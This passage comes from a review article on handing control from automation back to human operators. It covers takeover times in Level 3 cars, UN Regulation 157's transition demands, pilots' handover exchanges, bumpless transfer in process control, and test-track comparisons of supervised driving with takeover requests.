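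None of the takeovers ended in a crash, but most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds of warning. Results were best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver's first deliberate input, with drivers braking less sharply and feeling less at risk. Liang and colleagues suggest that leaving more time than that would add little.

The experiment gives only weak support for that suggestion. Everyone had 7 seconds, so only drivers who acted within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. The experiment therefore compared quick responses with slow ones, and the quick ones may have come from more skilled drivers or easier situations. It also could not show the effect of a buffer longer than 7 seconds, because no driver could have had one.

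Liang and colleagues derived a rule for warning time from the drivers' stated preferences. The car takes the driver's predicted takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if it is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver expected to take 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds' warning, and one expected to take 4 would get 9.30. The rule needs smoothing, because a driver expected to take 3.1 seconds would get less warning than one expected to take 2.9.

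Compared with a fixed 7 seconds, the rule reduced the average error in matching drivers' preferred time budgets by 13%, and reduced a measure that penalises large errors more heavily by 16%. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from giving everyone more than 7 seconds, which most drivers wanted. The drivers never experienced the adaptive warnings, so the experiment does not show whether these warnings would help them take over more safely.

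Such a system also has to predict the takeover time before it makes the request. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used machine learning to model 466 takeovers by 57 drivers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster. Driving quality depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far drivers felt their ability exceeded the demands of the task. But the model's inputs included questionnaires that drivers completed after each takeover. These help explain what happened, but a car could not use them to decide when to make the request.

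A driver's state may also matter less than what is on the road. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Before the request, the drivers were doing nothing else, having a conversation or performing a spoken memory task. The researchers measured heart activity, sweating, blood flow in the front of the brain and driving behaviour. The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Drivers took longer to deal with the pedestrian than with the crashed vehicle, and their manoeuvres varied more.

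The secondary tasks had smaller effects on driving, but neither required drivers to hold anything or look away from the road. The result fits the meta-analysis but does not show that a handheld phone would matter as little. The simulator also recorded the driver's inputs only once a second, which is coarse when the differences are often shorter than that. Still, a car that monitored only its driver would miss much of what determines how long a takeover lasts.

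Simpler signals, such as whether the driver is holding a tablet, may be more useful than brain or heart measurements for now. In their review, Liang and colleagues rate sensors that monitor the steering wheel, pedals and surrounding traffic as widely validated for predicting takeover time. They class measurements from wearable devices as still emerging, partly because movement interferes with them.

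### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and simulators can distort the results in either direction. Participants usually know a takeover is coming, and they often perform several. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition. Since drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover, many of the published average takeover times are probably shorter than those of a driver who has not had a request for months.

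On the other hand, participants in a simulator are in no danger, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a motorway, which would make the published times too long. We cannot tell from these studies how far the two biases cancel out. Comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the times themselves, so holding a phone is likely to slow real drivers too, though the delay may not be exactly 1.33 seconds.

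Researchers usually leave participants who never respond out of the average takeover time, because they have no time to record. Experiments also tend to be short. In Liang and colleagues' study of adaptive warnings, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, which is long enough to become absorbed in a task but not to become bored or drowsy.

The available records from real roads give little indication of how quickly a commuter reading email could take over. Liang and colleagues' review includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. This is much faster than the simulator average, but the companies were testing automated cars with trained drivers whose job was to watch the road.

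### When the operator is asleep

The 1.19-second delay for drivers with their eyes closed is weak evidence about drivers who have been asleep, since someone resting with closed eyes can be wide awake. A person who has been asleep may also have sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. It usually fades within about half an hour, but can last longer after deep sleep or when the person is short of sleep.

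Some airlines let one of the two pilots nap in the cockpit during a quiet part of the cruise. EASA guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and then allows 20 minutes for recovery, during which the pilot should not take control. This recovery period is more than a hundred times as long as the warning in a Level 3 car.

A pilot who acts too soon after waking can make matters worse. In January 2011, the first officer of an Air Canada Boeing 767 woke over the Atlantic after a nap of about 75 minutes. He thought an oncoming aircraft was about to hit the 767 and pushed the nose down, though the other aircraft was due to pass 1,000 feet below. The sudden manoeuvre injured 16 people. Canadian investigators found that he was suffering from sleep inertia.

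The problem would grow if airlines put fewer pilots on long flights. These flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay on duty while others rest. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. A 2025 study for EASA could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. The risks it identified included sleep inertia, fatigue, the lack of a second pilot to catch mistakes, and the chance of the pilot on duty falling ill.

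This conclusion means that the case for the change is unproven. The study did not measure how many accidents the change would cause. But the time a resting pilot needs to return and take over is a serious obstacle. The captain of Air France 447, who had only just gone to rest, was back in the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft had already stalled. A sleeping colleague can help with a problem that develops over half an hour, such as a diversion to another airport. In a faster emergency, the pilot on duty and the automation would have to keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot was fully awake.

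## How should a handover procedure work?

A handover procedure should start before the automation reaches its limit. The automation detects that the limit is coming, alerts the operator and checks that they are able to respond. It shows what the system is doing and why the operator needs to take over. Control then passes to the operator, and both sides confirm who has it. If nobody responds, the automation moves to a safer state by itself.

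Three existing procedures each handle part of a handover well. Airline pilots follow a fixed spoken exchange when one takes the controls from the other. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that steer and control speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h, specifies how a Level 3 car must return control to its driver. In process control, engineers use a technique called bumpless transfer to keep valve and heater settings from jumping when control switches between a computer and an operator.

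### Detecting the limit early

Under Regulation 157, the timing of a takeover request, or "transition demand", depends on whether the event that prompts it is known in advance. For a known event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

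Suppose the car waits T seconds after the request and then brakes at a deceleration a. From speed v, it covers

vT + v²/(2a)

metres before it stops. The regulation normally has the car wait at least 10 seconds and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². That adds up to about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 525 metres at 130 km/h.

A digital map can easily give half a kilometre's notice of an exit, but a car's sensors may not recognise roadworks from that far away. Regulation 157 therefore does not rely on the driver to deal with sudden obstacles, and requires the car to be able to stop by itself before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. The regulation does not cover Level 2 cars such as the Xiaomi SU7.

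It is hard to build a car that stays safe while it waits for its driver to respond. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters that a Level 3 system has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over. He said the wait would be at least six seconds and probably much longer, according to the report in TimesLIVE.

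### Asking the driver to look first

Sometimes a car can predict where it might need help but not whether it will. Its map shows a pedestrian crossing ahead, for example, but not whether anyone is about to step onto it. The car could then issue a monitoring request, which tells the driver to look at the road without taking over.

Lu and colleagues tested monitoring requests with 41 drivers in a simulator. The request came 12 seconds before the car reached a zebra crossing. If pedestrians then crossed, the car issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In the comparison condition, drivers got only the takeover request. The monitoring request drew drivers' eyes to the road, and they then took over better than with the takeover request alone. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

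The drivers who received monitoring requests had about seven more seconds to look at the road, so the experiment cannot show whether having two stages helped or whether the benefit came only from the earlier warning. A single takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have worked as well. But drivers would then have had to take over at every crossing, usually unnecessarily, while a monitoring request only requires them to look at the road.

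Twelve seconds is also consistent with another of Lu's experiments, in which 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their sense of how many cars were around them stopped improving once the clips reached somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Drivers must also choose the right manoeuvre, and when 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a car stopping ahead, they did so in only 75% of the 9-second hazardous clips.

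A monitoring request cannot replace a takeover request. In a study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, some drivers who had been prompted to watch did nothing when a hazard appeared. Drivers may also start to ignore monitoring requests if hardly any are followed by a hazard, and one simulator session is too short to show whether they do. Some designers have instead tried a display that continuously shows the automation's confidence level. Lu points out that such displays require constant attention and that drivers easily neglect them while doing something else.

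### Alerts that people notice

An alert has to reach people wherever they are looking. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over sooner after a sound than after a visual signal alone. Regulation 157 requires a visual signal together with either a sound or a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver does not respond, the car must strengthen the request within four seconds of starting it, and the request must include a signal the driver can feel from then on.

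Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over Again*, tested takeover requests on 24 drivers in a simulator, using sound, seat vibration, or both. Drivers touched the wheel slightly sooner with both than with vibration alone, but the timing of braking and lane changes did not differ significantly. Most drivers did not notice that some alerts came from only the left or the right, and nearly all passed a stopped vehicle on the left whichever side the alert came from. Vibration on one side of the seat is therefore a poor way to tell an untrained driver where to steer.

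More urgent alerts are not always better. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones.

Gomaa and colleagues wanted to adapt alerts to the driver and the surroundings. They ran two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 people, who typed text or did a visual search while the car drove through the countryside or a city. One study compared a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The other compared giving drivers 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take over. Based on the results, they suggest longer warnings in the line of sight for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings on the lower display for hazardous takeovers in simple ones.

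The suggestion about hazards needs caution. If a car has detected a hazard 12 seconds away, waiting to alert the driver until it is 4 seconds away takes away time that a driver who is slow to respond needs. The studies also compared fixed settings, so they do not show that switching between settings would work better than always using a good fixed alert.

A simpler way to adapt an alert is to interrupt whatever the driver is doing. Regulation 157 requires the car's own screens to stop showing films, games and other distractions as soon as the car issues a takeover request. This works well for a driver watching the dashboard, but it doesn't interrupt a phone or laptop.

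### Checking that the person can respond

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or has climbed into the back. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to monitor the driver all the time. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available.

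If a driver falls asleep just after giving those signs, the slowest schedule that the regulation permits looks like this:

| Seconds after the last signs | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Warns the driver |
| 45 | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 | Strengthens the request and adds a signal the driver can feel |
| 55 | May begin to stop |

A car at 130 km/h travels about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. That is acceptable only if the car can drive safely throughout, so the regulation requires the system to keep operating until the driver takes over or the car begins to stop.

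Blinking shows that drivers are awake, but not that they know what the traffic is doing. The regulation applies a stricter test at the moment of transfer. Taking hold of the wheel in response to the request ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, because their eyes are on the road ahead or the mirrors, or their head is turned towards the driving task. (Drivers can also override the system by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.)

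This still falls short of the "full" handover that Wintersberger and colleagues describe, because a driver can watch the road without understanding the situation. People can check each other's understanding by asking questions, but a driver with ten seconds to take over has little time to answer one.

### Showing the state and the reason

The alarm on Air France 447 gave the pilots no reason for the handover. Regulation 157 only partly avoids this problem. It requires a car to display whether the system is on, any failure that affects it and the takeover request, but not the reason for an ordinary request. Drivers can usually see the reason if it is roadworks, but if the software has lost the lane markings, they may search the road for a hazard that isn't there.

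Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested what such messages should contain. In a simulator, a car that could brake automatically announced what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. People drove most safely when they heard both, but disliked getting so much information. They preferred to hear only the reason, and drove worst when they heard only what the car was doing. These people were already driving, so the result may not fully apply to someone who has to look up from a laptop and take over. But it suggests that if there is time for only one short message, the message should give the reason.

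The person may also need to know how much the automation is compensating for a problem. If a tyre is soft, for example, the message could be "Car pulling right" rather than a steering angle in degrees, which few drivers would know how to use.

The car can also keep the driver's view clear. Regulation 157 requires the system to control the demister, wipers and lights so that a driver who resumes control can see out. A driver who has spent half an hour watching a film may not have noticed the windscreen fogging up.

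### Transferring control without a jump

Most automatic controllers in process plants use a version of proportional-integral control. The controller sets its output, such as how far a steam valve is open, according to

u = Kp·e + I, with I = Ki ∫ e dt

where u is the output and e is the error, meaning the target minus the measured value. The first term responds to the present error. The integral term, I, adds up past errors, so it gradually settles at the output needed to hold the target when the error is zero. Kp and Ki set how strongly the controller responds to each.

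Say a vessel should be at 80 °C but is at 77 °C, so e is 3. An operator is heating it by hand with the steam valve 55% open. Kp is 2 percentage points per degree, and Ki is 0.02 points per degree per second. When the operator switches the controller on, its first output is 2 × 3 plus whatever value the integral term has.

| Integral term at the switch | First output | Jump from 55% |
|---|---|---|
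| Left at 40 from the last time the controller was on | 46% | 9 points down |
| Kept adding up errors for ten minutes of manual control, reaching 76 | 82% | 27 points up |
| Set to 49 | 55% | None |

If the controller resumes with the integral term's old value, the valve closes somewhat even though the vessel is too cold. If the integral term has kept running, it has added up errors that the controller could not correct, and the valve opens suddenly. For bumpless transfer, the software sets the integral term to the operator's output minus the proportional term, which here is 55 − 6 = 49. The output then starts where the operator left it. The integral term rises from 49 by 0.06 points a second at first, so the controller corrects the temperature gradually.

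A handover goes the other way, from controller to operator, and is simpler. Suppose the controller has the valve at 62% and the manual setting is still at 30% from the previous shift. If the operator switches to manual, the valve drops by 32 percentage points at once. To prevent this, the software makes the manual setting continuously follow the automatic output, so both are at 62% when the operator switches. On older panels, operators had to match the two settings themselves before switching. The pilot at Nogales had to match the levers on the second console in a similar way, but failed to do so.

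Bumpless transfer guarantees only that the output doesn't jump at the switch. The output may already be wrong, or may soon become wrong. If a slow leak has made the controller open the valve by one point every minute, the valve stops opening when the operator takes over, and the vessel starts to cool. A display of the controller's output over the last half hour would warn the operator to keep opening the valve.

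### Gradual transfer through shared steering

Software can't set how hard a driver pushes on a steering wheel the way it can set a valve's starting position. If the automation has been applying a turning force of 2 newton metres to hold the car straight in a crosswind, an abrupt switch leaves the driver to supply all of it at once. If the automation fades out over five seconds, the driver has to add only 0.4 newton metres each second and can feel how much force the car needs. A gradual fade would give drivers time for the physical adjustment that Russell, Harbott and colleagues observed on their test track.

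Regulation 157 allows the car to keep helping with steering after the driver switches the automated system off, and to reduce that help gradually so that the driver gets used to the task.

In *Sharing Control with Haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared steering with 42 people, who drove round bends in a simulator either alone or with automation that pushed on the same steering wheel. With shared steering, the car's largest sideways error was 11% smaller than when they drove alone, and drivers reversed the wheel's direction 16% less often. Full automation reduced the largest error by 35% but left the driver with nothing to do but watch. The study is good evidence that people can steer together with a machine, but weaker evidence for a gradual handover, because these drivers weren't returning their attention to the road from something else.

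Gradual transfer also has drawbacks. While both are steering, a driver who feels the wheel moving may think the car is still in control. The transfer takes time, so it does not suit an emergency. If the car is handing over because its sensors have failed, its share of the steering may be wrong. A short transfer with a clear signal at the end, used only when the automation is still working properly, would avoid most of these problems.

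### Confirming who has control

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends a three-part exchange when one pilot gives control to another. The pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls" and keeps flying until the other takes hold and replies "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to check that the other is flying.

The most important rule is that control stays where it is until the other party confirms the handover. On Air France 447, the right-seat pilot took back control without announcing it, so his colleague had no chance to confirm. The autopilot had already disconnected without waiting for a pilot to accept control. Its designers may have had little choice, since it could no longer rely on the speed readings, but an automatic system that still works can wait for a reply.

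A Level 3 car under Regulation 157 does wait for a reply, which the driver gives with hands and eyes instead of speech. A change in the display then confirms that the system is off. This confirmation is the weakest part, because the regulation requires only a visual signal, which a driver who should now be looking at the road may miss. A short spoken message would be closer to what pilots do.

The regulation does more to prevent accidental transfers. A driver who switches the system off with its button must do so deliberately, such as by pressing it twice, and the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment. The car also may not drop automatically from Level 3 into another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, because a driver might believe they had full control while the car was still doing part of the driving, or the reverse. Kyle Shanahan's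 two possible explanations for his crash were that he switched the system off by accident and that it malfunctioned while he was looking away. The button requirement would address only the first.

In an emergency, the car may need to do more than wait for the driver to accept control. If a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 lets the car delay switching off until the danger has passed, and lets it weaken or suppress a driver's input that would itself cause a collision. This may protect a startled driver who wrenches the wheel towards the next lane. But if the software is wrong, it may briefly prevent the driver from making the correct manoeuvre.

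### Comparing the three procedures

| Step | Exchange between pilots | Regulation 157 | Bumpless transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit early | Pilots can plan the exchange | Early enough to stop before a planned event; otherwise on detection | Not covered |
| Alert | Speech | Visual signal plus a sound or a signal the driver can feel, stronger within 4 seconds | Not covered |
| Check the person | The spoken reply | Seat, belt and signs of availability, then attention at the transfer | Not covered |
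| Show state and reason | A spoken briefing if needed | System status and failures | The operator's normal displays |
| Transfer | On the reply | When an attentive driver takes the wheel, or a driver overrides the system | Output starts from its last value |
| Confirm | Repeated statement and a look | Visual signal | Manual or automatic indicator |
| If nobody responds | The first pilot keeps flying | The car stops | The controller stays on |

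The pilots' procedure can be short because both pilots are normally awake and following the flight. A captain returning from a rest also needs a briefing. Bumpless transfer covers even less. It keeps a plant's valves from jumping at the switch to manual control, but it is not a complete handover procedure because it assumes that an operator has already decided to take over.

Regulation 157 covers the most steps because it has to work for a lone driver who may not have been watching the road at all. A car could also use spoken confirmation, as pilots do, and alert the driver to any steady correction it has been making. The regulation's 10-second wait would be of little use to a plant operator, who may need half an hour to understand what is happening.

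### When to stop without handing over

If the driver of a Level 3 car does not respond, Regulation 157 requires a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach. The driver can still take over while it is slowing. Once it has stopped, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the car is next started. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

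In some situations, the machine should act without involving anyone. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead, the car should brake, since few drivers could look up and respond in that time. The car should also act on its own if it has detected that the driver is asleep or has collapsed. Bainbridge argued that a system should shut itself down if that is simple and cheap, as it is for many machines. For example, a warehouse robot that loses its position can stand still until someone comes.

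When stopping carries some risk, designers have to compare it with the risk of a failed takeover. Suppose people fail on a share p of requests, each failure causes harm H, and a stop causes harm S on average. Handing over with no fallback is then better than stopping only if pH is less than S. If people fail on one request in 200, a handover is worth the risk only if stopping is more than 1/200 as harmful as a failed takeover. A stop on a wide hard shoulder in daylight may well be less harmful than that, but a stop in the fast lane at night may not be.

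Most designs combine the two by requesting a takeover first and stopping if there is no response. This protects against a driver who does nothing, but not against one who does the wrong thing. The co-pilot of Air France 447 responded within seconds, so a fallback that depends on no response would not have been triggered. To protect against wrong inputs, the system has to limit what the person can do in the first moments, but those limits can also block a driver's correct inputs.

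Stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous because following drivers do not expect it. A driver at 130 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes hard needs about 117 metres to stop, and in fog or just over the crest of a hill may see the stationary car too late. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a car can often reach the hard shoulder, but if the road has none or a sensor has failed, it may still have to stop in its own lane.

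Other systems cannot safely stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a patient on a ventilator has to keep breathing. In a reactor where the chemicals give off heat, shutting down the cooling pumps can cause the explosion that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each part. If power fails, for example, one spring opens the cooling valve and another closes the fuel valve. Vehicle designers can similarly let a car with a minor fault continue slowly to the next exit instead of stopping immediately.

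### Newer UN rules

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems this June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the regulations cover both systems that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request and systems that do not. A system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

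These steps are close to those of Regulation 157, but the new rules take a different approach to proving safety. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in use. This could let a manufacturer fit the warning to the situation instead of designing for a fixed ten seconds, but it may also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the warning is long enough.

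The new rules do not yet replace the old ones. They come in two versions, a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the notice, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new regulation.

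The time limits given above still appear to apply to systems approved under Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements up to 2025, on subjects such as electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the handover times.

### The Level 3 market in 2026

Carmakers disagree about whether a car that hands control back to its driver is worth selling.

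| Company | Position | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Dropping its system from the updated 7 Series | Too little demand to make a profit |
| Mercedes-Benz | Halted its US programme; plans an upgraded system in a few years | Limits on speed, conditions and location reduced demand |
| Stellantis | Shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 | Cost, difficulty of validation, limited interest from buyers |
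| Ford | Eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028 | Saves drivers time |
| General Motors | Eyes-off motorway driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ | Saves drivers time, brings in new revenue |

Cost is a large part of the explanation. TimesLIVE reports that McKinsey found in an industry survey that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. According to S&P Global, early systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 but, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but few other countries had written Regulation 157's rules into national law.

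A manufacturer is more likely to have to pay for a crash if a Level 3 system was driving. Carmakers can avoid that added risk by selling hands-free Level 2 systems, which now offer many of the same features. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes Mercedes-Benz and BMW as leaving Level 3 only temporarily, which fits a commercial decision better than a judgement that handovers can never be safe.

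None of the three companies that drew back gave the danger of handovers as its main reason. But safety and cost are related. Much of the money goes on the sensors, computers and validation a car needs to drive safely while its driver puts down a laptop. A company that skimped on these could sell a cheaper system, but its handovers would be more dangerous. Where a company found the system too expensive, part of that expense may therefore have been the cost of making handovers safe.

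GM rejects the Level 3 label. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in New York, Walford reports. He argued that a gap separates systems that need a ready human from systems that do not, and said GM intends to skip it. Its test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and power, so a single failure need not force an immediate handover. Earlier reports said that a person would still have to take over for motorway exits and complex city streets. If so, GM's drivers will still face handovers, but the car can predict most of them several minutes ahead. Whether GM avoids Level 3 will depend on what the car does at an exit when its driver is asleep.

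## Is occasional intervention safer than continuous control?

A good handover procedure makes a takeover less likely to fail, but a designer could avoid takeovers altogether by leaving the person in control throughout. People in continuous control also make mistakes. Automation can prevent many of these, but it introduces errors of its own, and handovers occasionally fail. Automation with occasional intervention is safer than continuous control only if it prevents serious errors more often than it causes them.

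Supervision may be less safe than it looks. It requires a person to monitor the machine continuously, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. Some of the most worrying results with cars come from drivers who were supervising.

### The three arrangements compared

| Measure | Continuous control | Supervision | Intermittent intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error during normal running | Usually highest | Low if the automation is good, and the person may catch some of its errors | Low only if the automation is good, because nobody is checking it |
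| Response to a fault | Usually fastest | Slower, and sometimes absent | Depends on whether the automation detects the fault and how much warning it gives |
| Workload | Fairly steady | Little to do, but constant attention | Low, with a sudden peak at each takeover |
| Retained skill | Regular practice | Little manual practice, but some mental practice for those who follow closely | Little of either, unless somebody schedules it |

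There is fairly direct evidence for automation's advantage in normal running. For example, Mulder, Abbink and Boer measured smaller steering errors under full automation. Supervision and intermittent intervention both get this benefit, because the automation does the same work in each. But when the automation makes a mistake without detecting it, a supervisor has some chance of noticing, while a driver reading email has almost none. A system that lets people look away therefore has to be considerably better than a supervised one to reach the same error rate.

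Lu and colleagues list two opposite workload problems: mental underload while the automation works reliably, and overload when the operator suddenly has to solve a problem. A person on call may go from one to the other within seconds. A supervisor faces a smaller change in workload but has to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

The comparison of retained skill is mostly inference, because none of the experiments described so far followed similar groups under all three arrangements for months. Airline pilots supervise for most of a flight, and those in NASA's simulator had kept their manual flying skills better than their navigation and diagnosis skills. Someone who doesn't follow the flight would presumably lose more skill. The response to a fault is easier to study because it takes minutes rather than months.

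### Supervised drivers who saw the hazard and crashed

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes two test-track experiments from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that bear directly on the choice between supervision and intermittent intervention. The participants sat in a real car that appeared to drive itself, but a test driver in the back could control it with a hidden second steering wheel and set of pedals.

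In the first experiment, 76 people supervised the car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stuffed rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The automation neither avoided the object nor gave any warning. Twenty-eight percent of the drivers crashed into it (rounded up to a third in the thesis's abstract).

Video showed that these drivers were looking at the road ahead, and all but one of the 76 visibly reacted with surprise. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, while others steered too late. In interviews afterwards, they said they had expected the car to avoid the object. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed.

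In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, complacent people apparently checked too little. A driver who sees a stationary object and waits for the car to steer round it has a different problem, which an eye-tracking camera would not detect.

The experiment also tested a common safeguard, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Participants with this requirement crashed to the same extent as those without it and began steering at similar times. Holding the wheel did not make drivers realise that they had to steer when an obstacle was straight ahead. Pipkorn adds that the requirement may still help with other hazards, such as a car drifting out of its lane, or discourage drivers from picking up a phone.

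### Why the second experiment is not a direct comparison

In the second experiment, 17 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. The car issued a takeover request before reaching a simulated roadworks zone, a narrow path marked with cones. All 17 took over and drove through without hitting a cone.

Because the experiments differed in several other ways, they don't show that people do better when they can look away and respond to a request than when they have to supervise. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), the published account of the second experiment, gives more detail about the timing and practice.

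| | Supervised driving | Takeover on request |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 76 | 17 |
| Task beforehand | Watching the road | Playing a game |
| Time in automation before the event | 30 minutes | 4.5 or 14 minutes |
| Event | Object in the lane | Path through cones |
| Warning | None | About 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone |
| Practice with the event | None | Two earlier passes by hand |
| Collisions | 28% of drivers | None |

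The researchers designed the cone zone to require careful steering but not an emergency manoeuvre. The drivers had already been through it twice, so they knew what they would have to do. If they had faced the same 28% risk as the supervising drivers, the chance of all 17 avoiding a collision would have been only about 1 in 270, which makes luck a poor explanation for the difference. But the easier event, the practice and the shorter time in automation could each explain part of it, so we cannot credit the result to the takeover request or to intermittent intervention in general.

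### The same event with a takeover request

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes a later experiment that removed some of these differences. A vehicle ahead again swerved to reveal an obstacle after 30 minutes of driving, but this time the obstacle was always an inflatable car. Some participants were free to do as they liked while the car drove itself, and got a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. Others got no warning and drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver.

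| Arrangement | Drivers | Warning before the obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (first experiment) | 76 | None | 28% |
| Adaptive cruise control, driver steering | 15 | None | None |
| Automated driving, late request | 17 | 9 seconds | None |
| Automated driving, early request | 16 | 18 seconds | None |

The takeover request cannot be the whole explanation, because the drivers using cruise control avoided the obstacle without one. All 15 said they knew they needed to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who are already steering do not expect the car to steer round something for them. Drivers who took over on request had to press two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive. All but one of the 33 said they understood that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The drivers who crashed in the first experiment had not realised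 this, although the researchers had told everyone beforehand about the system's limits and the kinds of event they would need to respond to.

The problem with supervision here may therefore have been that some drivers were unsure whether they or the car would act. Steering and speed control worked so well for half an hour that some drivers came to believe the car would handle obstacles too. Both continuous control and a clear handover make that belief less likely.

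This comparison still draws on separate experiments, and researchers did not randomly assign people across all four arrangements. The groups were also small. Even if 9% of drivers would crash after a takeover request, 33 safe takeovers in a row would happen about one time in twenty. All participants in the Chalmers track experiments were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving, and they drove without other traffic.

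### What a takeover request takes for granted

In the follow-up, the automation requested a handover earlier than real cars might be able to. The vehicle ahead hid the obstacle until about three seconds before the participants would have reached it, apart from a brief glimpse as they came over a crest. At 70 km/h, a request made 9 seconds ahead comes about 175 metres from the obstacle, and one made 18 seconds ahead comes about 350 metres from it. At those distances, a car's own sensors might not detect a stationary car with another vehicle in between. Pipkorn and colleagues mention communication between vehicles as a way to get the information earlier.

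In the supervised experiment, by contrast, the automation never detected the obstacle, so the two arrangements were tested with the same obstacle but different failures. Nobody tested drivers who were looking at a tablet when the automation missed the obstacle and issued no takeover request. They would almost certainly have done worse than the supervising drivers, 72% of whom avoided it.

The longer warning also mattered for a few drivers. Drivers took an average of 4.4 seconds to switch off the automation after the late request and 5.0 seconds after the early one, but three of the 16 drivers with the early request needed 10 seconds or more. Two of them did not press the buttons properly at first, and the third had her feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think that with only 9 seconds' warning, these three would probably have reacted too late or even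 crashed. The late-request group's perfect record may therefore be partly due to which drivers happened to be in it.

A driver can also have control without looking at the road. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that on public roads, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. They sometimes looked at the instrument display instead. On the test track, the researchers knew when the hazard would appear, so they could give the request early enough. On a road, another hazard might appear while the driver is still checking whether the automation is off.

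### Takeovers compared with manual driving

Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that a takeover without a crash can still be rougher than manual driving. Measuring the difference requires a manual baseline, in which people drive through the same event without automation.

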